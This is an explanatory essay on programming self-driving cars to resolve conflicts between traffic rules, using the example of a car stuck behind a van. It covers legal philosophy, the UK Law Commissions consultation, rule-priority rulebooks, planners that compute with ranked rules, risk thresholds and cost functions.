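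The emotion is only a label meaning that the waiting time is over. Morignot and Nashashibi left the length of the wait to cognitive psychology, but psychologists can only find out how long people wait, which doesn't settle how long a car should. Another of their rules sends the car along the pavement when that is the only way past. As printed, this rule doesn't require the pavement to be clear, although the rule for the opposite lane does require that lane to be clear. Some lower layer of software would presumably stop for pedestrians, but the omission is still awkward in a rule about when a car may break the law, and it is easy to miss because the list of conditions otherwise looks complete.

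Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, kept closer to the legal text. They went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand, left out those that make no sense for software (such as the one about tinted glasses), and split others into parts. The result was 313 coded rules for a program called RoTRA, which advises a car but doesn't control it. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, its intentions and a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency". A rule r applies in a situation s when

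beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s), intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s), and context(r) = context(s)

RoTRA returns a list of actions only if the car holds every belief and intention that the rule lists and the contexts match. It labels an action "must" if the action has legal backing and "should" if it is only advice.

A version of rule 145 in this format might forbid a car to continue if its software has identified a pavement in its path and the context as standard. A computer can check these conditions in about a millisecond, but another part of the software must first decide the hard legal questions, such as whether a worn track across the grass is a footpath, or whether an ambulance three cars back makes the context an emergency.

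RoTRA also returns some general duties, including a legal duty to show consideration for others. Collenette and colleagues say defining consideration was beyond the scope of their work. On an empty verge, where no specific rule applies, the car would receive little advice beyond these general duties. Collenette and colleagues also tested a simulated car that obeyed only the "must" rules, and called it "morally bankrupt". It turned right in front of oncoming traffic and stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking. Strictly speaking, it drove legally, but they would have failed it in a driving test.

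The Dutch researcher Henry Prakken examined the general problem in a 2017 article on making self-driving cars conform to traffic law. He searched Dutch traffic law for the features that usually make law hard to program, such as exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and the need for common sense. According to Collenette and colleagues, he considered three approaches: guaranteeing compliance in advance, modelling traffic and its rules explicitly, and training the car to comply. For the French rule, a guarantee would mean proving that the car never leaves the carriageway without absolute necessity, and the proof would hold only for the engineers' formal definition of "absolute necessity". A car with an explicit model of the rules would need the same definition, and a trained car would need examples that somebody had already judged to be necessary or unnecessary.

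Prakken wanted researchers to concentrate on safe and anticipatory driving rather than trolley problems. When the van is blocking the lane, a car that notices it early enough may be able to turn off before joining the queue, so the legal question would not arise.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit seems much easier to program than a word like "necessity". As the Oxford Uehiro blog explained, speeding is an offence of strict liability, so the driver's reasons don't matter. A program should only have to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this by giving 52 programmers the same recording of a car's speed and the same list of speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*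 (2013).

The Law Commissions describe how students each wrote a program to count one driver's speeding offences. The driver had tried to keep to the speed limit for just over an hour. One group of students followed "the letter of the law", another followed its intent, and the rest received further written guidance. Their programs counted between 0 and 932 offences.

A speed limit doesn't specify how much tolerance to allow or when one offence ends and the next begins, and much of the spread came from these two choices. Suppose a car is 2 mph over the limit for forty seconds, and later for another twenty, with one reading per second. A program that issues a ticket for every reading issues 60. One that treats each unbroken spell as a single offence issues 2, and one with a 5 mph tolerance issues none. The students also made no allowance for the time a driver needs to slow down after passing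 a sign with a lower limit, although the experimenters thought this was worth considering.

The experiment is more informative about enforcing a speed limit than about obeying one. A car that always stays a little below the limit would presumably get no tickets from any reasonable version of the program. The blocked lane offers no such margin, because the car can stay off the grass only by holding up everyone behind it. The counting problem also returns if engineers give driving on the verge a violation score. Somebody has to decide whether 25 m on grass counts as one violation or 25, and whether the score halves if only two wheels leave the carriageway.

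### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have long debated whether such trouble affects only a rule's borderline cases. In a 1958 article, the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. An official can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but the wording doesn't settle those in the penumbra, so the official has to choose, considering what the rule ought to achieve. Hart later called this feature of general words their "open texture".

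The Law Commissions use the example to describe a conversation between a lawyer and an engineer. The engineer asks what a vehicle is, and the lawyer answers that it is any wheeled conveyance for transporting a person. The engineer concludes that the rule bans pushchairs. The lawyer disagrees, because parks generally allow pushchairs and the rule would have mentioned them if it were meant to ban them, and the engineer may start to feel that the lawyer doesn't know what a definition is.

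The American philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart that people need to know a rule's purpose to apply it, even in cases that look clear. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man has nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Read literally, the rule applies to the waiting passenger but not to the man who has come to spend the night.

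Hart's defenders can answer that the truck does break the rule, and that a rule with a clear meaning can still have a silly result. Frederick Schauer, who defended Hart this way, thought the law sometimes has good reason to accept such results, because officials who are allowed to set a rule aside whenever its result looks silly will sometimes do so when they shouldn't.

The disagreement matters for the design of a car. Hart's distinction suggests a convenient design in which the car applies the rule in clear cases and waits or asks for help in doubtful ones. But if workers close a lane and lay ramps and cones to lead traffic over the pavement, the software would classify the surface as pavement with high confidence, and the car would not follow the cones. Fuller's examples show that software can be sure a word applies without being sure what the car should do. Yet programming a car to follow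 a rule's purpose requires somebody to know that purpose. Rule 145 might exist to prevent injuries, to protect paving stones, or to let people walk without having to think about cars. On an empty pavement at night, a heavy car is unlikely to hit anyone but can still crack the paving.

### What people told the Law Commissions

In 2018 the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. *Automated Vehicles* (2019), their analysis of the 178 responses to the whole consultation, gives the following figures.

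| Question | People answering | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 (56%) | no separate count |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 (52%) | no separate count |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing | 124 | 46 (37%) | no separate count |
| Exceed the speed limit within current tolerances | 123 | about 60 | about 60 |
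| Edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injury | 125 | about 30 | about 60 |

Companies, lawyers, transport bodies and campaign groups sent many of the responses, so the figures don't represent public opinion. The summary also calls opposition to edging through pedestrians a majority view, although about 60 out of 125 is just under half.

Respondents who would let the car mount the pavement mostly argued that it should have the same options as a human driver. Some opponents made the practical objections that hitting a kerb at speed can burst a tyre and that the sensors may miss someone coming out of a garden. The road safety charity Brake wanted people to know that no vehicle would ever enter their space, though it accepted slow movements onto the pavement to let emergency vehicles through. Checking that the pavement is empty wouldn't give people that assurance, because they would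 still have to wonder whether a car might come. Keeping traffic moving, the reason closest to the grass case, had the least support. But many of the objections concern kerbs and pedestrians, and the empty verge has neither. A few respondents mentioned grass, mainly as somewhere to park or as a field that cars have to cross at a festival.

The motoring organisation RAC submitted a poll of 2,201 motorists on speeding by self-driving cars. It found that 68% would let the cars exceed the limit to keep traffic flowing, 75% to avoid sharp braking at a lower limit, and 85% in the interests of safety. British police guidelines generally reserve fixed penalties for drivers who exceed the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) replied that this margin exists because measuring devices are imprecise and the police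 concentrate on serious offences, and that it was never permission to drive at 35. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, expected manufacturers to compete to offer faster cars, so that any tolerance would become the new limit.

Edging through pedestrians shocked many respondents, one of whom called it a "crazy question". The best argument for it came from Charles Fox, who studies how pedestrians and self-driving cars respond to each other. If people learn that a car will always stop, they can step in front of it whenever they like, and the car may never get anywhere. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately blocked automated minibuses about once every three hours. In simplified form, a pedestrian who gains g by stepping out, and suffers harm h with probability p, has a selfish reason to wait only if

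p · h > g

If the car never does any harm, the left side is zero. But Fox allowed that h could be an unpleasant consequence other than being hit, and another respondent suggested increasingly loud warnings or a spray of water. So his argument supports giving the car some way to discourage people much more strongly than it supports risking injuries.

### Obedience and its exceptions

The best argument for strict obedience is that legislators should decide the exceptions, because they make traffic law in public and voters can remove them. A company that programs its own exceptions changes the rules for its whole fleet without asking anyone. PACTS added that if a car deliberately programmed to break the law is in a collision, it is hard to see how the manufacturer could escape liability. The Law Commissions note that English judges have similarly been wary of a general defence of necessity for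 people, because it could encourage defendants to claim that breaking the law was reasonable.

Strict obedience also makes bad rules easier to notice. The engineer Chris Gerdes gave Inside Science the example of a car parked illegally beside double lines, where a strictly law-abiding car "might just sit there". This would be a nuisance for the drivers queuing behind it, but they would see the problem and could complain to the people who wrote the rule. If cars were programmed to cross the lines anyway, lawmakers might never fix the law.

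The argument for exceptions is that the text of a traffic law doesn't fully capture how it was meant to apply. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, point out that legislators wrote many laws expecting police and courts to apply them with leniency and discretion. The paper is about automated punishment, but the point also applies to self-driving cars, since a car that follows every traffic rule to the letter may be following a stricter law than legislators intended.

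Sometimes it would also be more dangerous. Suppose a child runs out too close for the car to stop, and the pavement beside it looks empty. The 1835 Act forbids swerving onto the pavement. The Law Commissions thought that no prosecutor would charge a human driver for swerving there, and that failing to swerve could even count as careless or dangerous driving. Some developers disagreed and thought the car only has to brake, and there is a real risk that a swerving car would hit someone its sensors had missed. But a developer who always forbids swerving can't claim that the law as a whole requires that rule.

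In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles recommended revising traffic rules where this would make these vehicles safer, and investigating when they could justifiably not comply with existing rules. It reasoned that traffic rules are a means to road safety, not an end in themselves. This is a good reason to swerve onto the pavement to avoid a child, if the pavement really is empty. It is a weaker reason for the car behind the van to drive over the grass. Doing so slowly may be safer than entering the oncoming lane, but it is probably no safer than waiting, and it mostly saves time for the people in the queue. Allowing it would therefore require a further argument that convenience can sometimes justify an exception.

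The two sides are closer than they look, because much of the case for strict obedience is directed at exceptions that companies make for themselves. It has little force against exceptions that legislators or regulators publish. Rule 129 is already such an exception, since it specifies the obstacle and requires a clear road. FiveAI, a British software developer, asked in 2018 for a "Digital Highway Code" with many more, including rules for when a car may mount the pavement. The Law Commissions agreed that this might be desirable but expected it to be extremely difficult, because it would mean writing down what drivers and prosecutors now leave to common sense. The British government could also address such cases publicly in its draft safety principles of 2026.

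An exception for grass could be modelled on rule 129. It would let the car use a public verge, at no more than 10 km/h, if this is necessary to pass a stationary vehicle and there are no people on the grass. This would keep the car off the private lawn and away from the children, and an outsider could check whether the car had complied. The exception would still need a waiting time to define "necessary", and a council that had just reseeded its verges would probably want a longer wait than the drivers in the queue would.

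## Ranking rules so that the less important one gives way

An exception like the one for public verges settles only one conflict between two rules, but a self-driving car has many rules. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note that writing an exception for every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable. Developers can instead rank the rules in advance, so that the less important ones give way when the car cannot obey them all.

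The rules that Morignot and Nashashibi wrote for passing an unloading lorry have no such ranking. Their program uses an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they are related, which they built from the driving experience of people in their laboratory. The ontology distinguishes things beside a lane that a car can only cross, such as a painted line, from things it can drive along, such as a pavement. If a lane has a line on one side and a pavement on the other, the rule for crossing the line and the rule for using the pavement can both apply, and neither has priority. This is hard to fix because the program's logic doesn't allow a conclusion to be withdrawn. The program also treats every statement as either true or false, so it can't rank a short trip along the pavement above a long one.

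### How a rulebook works

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with violation scores and an order of priority, used to compare outcomes. An outcome is everything relevant that happens on the road over some period, including the movements of other road users. Censi and colleagues don't exclude any outcome as infeasible, because a car that has only terrible options still has to choose the least bad one.

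Each rule r gives an outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero for full compliance and grows with the violation. If a rule about a 45 km/h limit scores any outcome with speeding as 1 and all others as 0, a car that has to speed up briefly to avoid a crash can't lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then improves the score even when the car can't avoid the collision, an incentive that Uber's software in Tempe lacked.

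The order of priority then determines which outcomes are better. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x scores better:

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Here r′ > r means that r′ has higher priority than r. An outcome that does worse on one rule can therefore make up for it only by doing better on a higher-priority rule. Outcome x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons never form a cycle.

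If every rule ranks above or below every other, the order is total. The car compares outcomes by the highest rule first and uses the next one only to break a tie. This is called lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way. The order may also be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked. Each of two outcomes may then be worse under some rule without being better under a higher-ranked one, so neither is better overall, and the car may choose either. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as a strength. They want regulators to fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, and manufacturers to fill in the rest.

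### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

Their main example is similar to the van case. A car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. For simplicity, three of the rules give scores of only 0 or 1.

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
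| c: leaves the lane to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: leaves the lane and takes a longer way round | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither has priority over the other. Path a is the worst because it doesn't get past the obstacle. Paths c and d differ only in length, so c is better because it is shorter. Path b is neither better nor worse than c or d, because it stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle, while they keep their distance but leave the lane.

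A developer who wants a definite answer can rank one rule above the other. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and if clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in planning experiments with a Renault Zoe. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle, while with clearance first, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

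A developer can also merge rules of equal rank, for example by multiplying each rule's score by a positive weight and adding the results. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues merged a rule against changing lanes near a junction with a rule against turning sharply, and the planned path depended on the weight they chose. So a ranking removes the need for weights only between rules of different rank.

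The last option is to add a new rule below all the others, where it can only break ties. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority, merging equal rules and adding a rule at the bottom preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook. A company could therefore start from a common international rulebook and refine it for each country without losing any of those preferences.

This guarantee limits what a new rule can do. Suppose the rulebook already tells the car to stay on the carriageway, and the company wants to add "make way for ambulances". If the company puts the new rule at the bottom, it will never get the car onto the verge, because the older rule outranks it. If the company puts it higher up, the car will make way, but the new rule may also reverse preferences that the company had already checked. Many of the rules that matter in unusual cases probably need to outrank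 older ones in this way. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

### Ranking the rules for the blocked lane

Four rules are enough to apply the method to the van. Two assumptions keep the example simple: passing the van on either side takes 25 m, and the rule about harm counts only collisions that the software predicts.

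| Rule and its score | Wait | Cross the line | Use the verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: predicted collisions with people or vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blockage: 1 if the car is still stuck after a set waiting time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line: metres driven beyond the solid line | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Carriageway: metres driven off the carriageway | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The rule about harm comes first in any sensible order. The other three rules can follow in six orders, and the table below shows what the car does under five of them once the waiting time is over. The sixth, like the order in the first row, puts blockage last, so it gives the same results. A path that would take the car towards children on the verge or a visibly approaching car breaks the rule about harm.

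| Order after harm | Both sides clear | Children on the verge | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, carriageway, blockage | waits | waits | waits |
| Blockage, line, carriageway | uses the verge | crosses the line | uses the verge |
| Line, blockage, carriageway | uses the verge | waits | uses the verge |
| Blockage, carriageway, line | crosses the line | crosses the line | uses the verge |
| Carriageway, blockage, line | crosses the line | crosses the line | waits |

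If blockage ranks last, the car waits for as long as the van stays, even if that is two days, because no delay can justify driving over even a metre of grass. If blockage ranks above at least one of the other two rules, the car may break a lower-ranked rule to get past the van, but never a higher-ranked one. For example, a rule against driving on private property, ranked above blockage, would keep the car off the lawn however long the queue became.

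Published orders differ in where they rank progress. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 19 driving rules, including separate rules for staying within the drivable area and staying on the correct side of the road. Its baseline order gives progress and passenger comfort the lowest priority, so a car that followed it would stay behind the van. Chang and colleagues expect users to adapt the order, and suggest that for an ambulance on duty, progress could rank above the rules about keeping to the road.

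Halder and colleagues rank their rules in two different orders in one paper. In their introductory example, which involves a broken-down vehicle, progress outranks staying in the lane, so the best path goes round the vehicle and back into the lane. In their longer list of twelve rules, staying in the lane is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last, so a car behind the same vehicle would presumably wait. Making way for ambulances is third, and in a simulated junction the car left its lane to let one through.

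The waiting time in the definition of blockage, not the ranking, determines how long the car waits before it moves. It serves the same purpose as the switch from "relaxed" to "nervous" in Morignot and Nashashibi's program. Without it, a car that ranked blockage above the carriageway rule would drive onto the grass as soon as it reached the van. The car also has to record how long it has been there, because Halder and colleagues' planner plans only three seconds ahead, and the penalty for waiting that long is always small.

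The score for driving on the verge needs similar care. If it measured only the car's greatest distance from the carriageway, returning promptly would not lower the score once the car was on the grass. Halder and colleagues found this weakness in a standard measure of lane violations. When they tried a measure that considered only time, the simulated car left the road and never returned to its lane. Counting metres driven on the grass avoids this, since every further metre adds to the score.

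### Where the order could come from

Traffic law sometimes contains a ranking. The American model code, for example, is stricter about leaving the roadway than about moving left of the centre, which suggests that staying on the roadway should rank above staying right of the centre line. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American traffic rules into four levels of priority by how strongly the law requires them. This ranking would settle a conflict between a legal duty and advice, but not one between two duties of the same legal force.

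A developer might then give the two rules equal rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses nearly the same pair, staying in the drivable area and respecting the lane's direction, as an example of equally important rules. For the van, equal rank doesn't settle which path to take, because one path does better on the rule about the line and the other on the rule about the carriageway. The developer would still have to combine the two scores and decide whether driving a metre onto the grass is worse than driving a metre over the line.

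Another way to choose an order is to compare it with what people prefer. Chang and colleagues tested theirs on a public dataset in which people had compared possible paths in 92 traffic scenarios. Their order agreed with the human preference for about 81% of the pairs, which is a good result because the typical person agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. However, limits in the dataset forced them to leave out the rule about progress, so the test provides no evidence on whether progress should rank last. The rank of that rule decides whether the car ever leaves its place behind the van.

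Using a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, though some improvement is expected when people fit an order to each scenario. One change concerned a scenario in which several pedestrians came close to the car. The baseline order favoured an evasive manoeuvre to keep more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it. Chang and colleagues concluded that the ranking may need to account for who is responsible for a violation.

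### Ranking by fault

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a model that defines the distances a car must keep and how it must respond when a distance becomes too short. For example, a car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop if that car brakes hard. A car that follows the model should never cause a crash, although other people may still crash into it.

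Censi and colleagues turn this into a ranking by splitting the rule against collisions in two. Avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. They write that this fully captures the concept of the 2017 model. It captures the preference, but the car still needs a way to determine whose fault a collision would be, and most of the detail in the original model serves that purpose.

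They also tested how fault affects the planner's choice. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (about 34 km/h), and they limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. With two rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

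The ranking by fault therefore led to the faster impact. Many people would accept that if the difference in speed were small, since it seems unfair to hit someone who is driving correctly to spare someone who isn't. But a strict ranking would require the same choice even if staying in the lane would kill the other driver and swerving would only dent a door, so in this respect it protects the manufacturer from liability better than it protects people.

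If a self-driving car crossed the line to pass the van on a blind bend and hit an oncoming car, it would probably be to blame. If it waited and another driver ran into the back of it, that driver would be at fault. Waiting, or using an empty verge, therefore ranks above crossing the line.

### How a planner computes with ranks

Several times a second, a planner has to find the best-ranked path among a huge number of possible ones. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) considers a simple version in which a path either satisfies or breaks each rule. With N rules in a total order, there are 2ᴺ combinations of satisfied and broken rules, each with its own rank. With three rules, a path that satisfies all of them has rank 1, one that satisfies only the most important rule has rank 4, and one that satisfies only the other two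 has rank 5. In the worst case, a planner might have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every combination. For nuTonomy's 15 rules, that would be 32,768 problems.

Veer and colleagues avoid this by turning the ranking into a single reward:

R = Σᵢ (aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ · sᵢ + ρᵢ/N)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the path satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't, and rule 1 is the most important. ρᵢ measures how comfortably the path satisfies the rule, or how badly it breaks it, and lies between −a/2 and a/2. If a is greater than 2, satisfying a rule is worth more than satisfying all the rules below it. Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01. With three rules, satisfying the first is then worth about 8.12 points, and satisfying the other two is worth 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. The ρ terms can make a difference of at most 2.01 points, which is less than the gap of 2.07, so they only decide between paths of the same rank.

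The planner searches in two stages. It first combines two accelerations with three steering angles to get six basic actions, then chains five actions together in every possible way. This gives 7,776 rough paths, and a graphics processor can generate them and pick the one with the highest reward in less than 0.04 seconds. The planner then improves that path with small adjustments. This second stage needs a good starting point because the reward has many local peaks, and the optimiser can get stuck on a poor one. The car carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again, a method called "receding horizon" planning. In the simulated road scenarios, each plan took just under a tenth of a second.

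The rules in these scenarios were, in order of priority, to avoid collisions, not to cross the solid line on the right, not to cross the dashed line on the left, to line up with the lane, to drive at 2 m/s or more, and to stay below 15 m/s. In one scenario, a stationary car blocked the lane, and the self-driving car was going too fast to stop. When there was a gap on the left, it crossed the dashed line. When another car was in the way on the left, it crossed the solid line and overtook on the shoulder. It did this without a programmed exception for the shoulder, because every other available path led to a collision.

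When the self-driving car was slow enough to stop, it stopped, and broke only the rule about minimum speed. The car behind the van is in the same situation, so under this ranking it would stay there. The planner readily leaves the road in an emergency but never for the sake of the queue, which some people would consider exactly right. However, Veer and colleagues gave the planner correct information about how the other vehicles would move, which no car on a real road has.

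Halder and colleagues keep track of how badly a path breaks each rule, and write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually get past the obstacle". They divide the violation of each rule into a few levels and pack the levels into one whole number. For the broken-down vehicle, this number is

s = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane

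with levels of 0 or 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for progress and 0 to 3 for the lane. A path that goes round the vehicle and returns to its lane has levels of 0, 1 and 1, so s = 5. One that stays in the lane and makes little progress has 0, 5 and 0, so s = 20. A path that ends in a collision has 1, 4 and 0, so s = 48. The worst possible result on the two lower rules is 27, which is less than 32, so no combination of them can outweigh a collision.

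A planner can minimise the result like an ordinary cost function, but the weights follow from the ranking and the number of levels, so nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay equal a metre of grass. This approach also makes the planner fast. Halder and colleagues compared it with the traditional method, which optimises the most important rule, holds that result fixed and moves on to the next. In 1,750 simulated scenarios, the traditional method failed to find a solution about half the time. When it succeeded, it took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for theirs. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) reports that the computation required has limited the use of ranked preferences in real-time systems.

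### When a tiny difference decides

So far, waiting, crossing the line and using the verge have all scored zero for harm, because the rule counted only predicted collisions. A more careful rule would count the chance of a collision. The main weakness of strict ranking is that a tiny difference in that chance can then decide what the car does. Suppose the chance of injuring someone is 1 in 10 million if the car waits, because a driver behind might not be paying attention, and 2 in 10 million if it drives slowly across the empty verge. Harm has the highest priority, so the car waits for ever. If a slight change in the sensor readings reversed the two estimates, it would drive onto the grass at once.

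In an example from Halder and colleagues, a path with scores of 3.005 and 100 on two rules beats a path with scores of 3.006 and 2, because the first rule has priority and 3.005 is lower. When scores can take any value, exact ties are rare, so the lower-priority rules almost never affect the choice.

Ignoring small differences on the higher rule can make the ranking of options circular. Suppose three paths have risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a million and delays of 30, 20 and 10 minutes, and the car ignores differences in risk below 1.5 in a million. It ranks the second path above the first because the delay is shorter, and the third above the second for the same reason. But it ranks the first above the third because that difference in risk is large enough to count, so every path ranks below another.

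The levels that Halder and colleagues use avoid such circles. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h could count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would be much more serious. If two paths are on the same level, they are compared on the next rule. This can reverse the order that strict ranking would have given, which developers sometimes want. But two almost identical scores can still fall on either side of a boundary, so that the tiny difference determines the ranking. In their tests, finer levels brought the results closer to those of strict ranking. They count this as an improvement, but it also brings back the excessive sensitivity that the levels were meant to reduce.

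Wongpiromsarn's solution is to set a threshold of acceptable risk for each rule. The score then becomes

max(risk − threshold, 0)

so all risks up to the threshold count as zero. Wongpiromsarn proves that this never leads to circular preferences. In Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, the same idea guides a planning algorithm, which stops reducing the risk under a rule once it is acceptable and moves on to the next one.

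The choice of threshold can change what the car does even if the ranking stays the same. In one of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement at 15 m/s. If it keeps its speed, the chance that somebody steps out is 0.1%. If it slows down gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some people think the car is letting them cross. The rule against collisions comes first, then lane keeping, and then traffic flow and comfort. If the car may accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, it keeps its speed. If that risk is too high, it either brakes to a stop or moves a metre out of its lane, depending on how much deviation the lane rule tolerates. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best for everyone, because the choice depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

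The same thing happens behind the van. Suppose the rules are ranked harm, blockage, carriageway, line, and the risk of harm is 1 in 10 million for waiting, 2 for driving on the verge and 200 for crossing the line near the blind bend. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, the car waits forever. With a threshold of 10, waiting and the verge are both acceptable, so the car follows the blockage rule and drives onto the verge. With a threshold of 500, all three options are acceptable, and the car crosses the line, taking a hundred times the risk to stay off the verge. To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how much extra danger a shorter queue or an undamaged verge is worth.

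## Putting numbers on risk, delay and damage

Instead of ranking rules, a developer can put a price on everything that matters and let the planner add up the bill. The planner then selects the action with the lowest expected cost, which for an action a is

cost(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ · hᵢ + damage + delay

Here pᵢ is the probability that the action leads to injury i, and hᵢ is how bad that injury would be. The other two terms are the expected cost of repairing property and the value of the time people lose. All the terms need the same unit, which is usually money.

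With this method, a tiny difference in risk counts for very little, so it can't keep the car behind the van for ever, as it can under a strict ranking. The drawback is that enough small inconveniences can together outweigh a serious danger.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) proposed a formula of this kind for crashes. In one example, an oncoming bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past works only if the bus returns to its lane, and otherwise leads to a worse crash. Goodall thought the hardest technical part was estimating the outcomes and their probabilities, and the hardest moral part was rating how severe each outcome would be.

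### Costs and constraints

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compared the cost functions used in control engineering to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an action is right. They compared constraints, another control engineering tool, to deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the outcome. A constraint likewise removes every path that breaks its rule, however well that path scores on the cost function.

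Their example of a cost function steers a car along a desired path:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from the path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. Gerdes and Thornton prefer to handle collisions with a constraint. A developer could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the weight of a jerk of the wheel, but weights that far apart can make the optimisation produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They also think a trade-off inside a cost function can hide how important a goal is.

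Sometimes constraints conflict and no path satisfies them all. Engineers therefore often use soft constraints, which are binding when some path can satisfy them and become very large penalties when none can. A car built this way follows its duties in ordinary driving and weighs outcomes only when those duties conflict.

Traffic law could be either a constraint or a cost. Gerdes and Thornton would treat it as a cost, because drivers already do, for example when they use the shoulder to get round a car waiting to turn left. Gerdes and Thornton found the idea of programming a car to bend the law "somewhat unsettling", but expected people to lose patience with cars that obeyed it rigidly.

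Gerdes and Thornton simulated a blocked lane with an oncoming lane on the left and a shoulder on the right. When both edges of the lane were hard constraints, the car stopped, which made the obstacle longer for the drivers behind it. When the penalty for crossing the centre line was low, as it might be where overtaking is legal, the car passed on the left if nothing was coming. For places with a poor view ahead, they suggest keeping that penalty high and letting the car use the shoulder, perhaps only after it has stopped. This case is similar to that of the van, but driving on a paved shoulder doesn't damage it, so they didn't need a price for repairs.

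### The blocked lane in dollars

A developer needs a value for every term to apply the formula to the van, and the values here are invented. If the car waits, it holds up seven people, including its passengers, for another 15 minutes, and an hour of each person's time is worth $20. Crossing the line takes about twice as long as an oncoming car needs to arrive from the bend. There is a 1 in 10 chance that an oncoming car appears during the manoeuvre, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that its driver then fails to stop and somebody suffers an injury valued at $500,000, so the chance of injury is 1 in 10,000. Driving on the empty verge carries a 1 in 10 million chance of the same injury and a 1 in 2 chance of leaving tyre tracks that cost $60 to repair.

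| Option | Delay | Injury | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7 × ¼ hour × $20 = $35 | $0 | $0 | $35 |
| Cross the line | $0 | $500,000 ÷ 10,000 = $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Use the verge | $0 | $500,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.05 | ½ × $60 = $30 | $30.05 |

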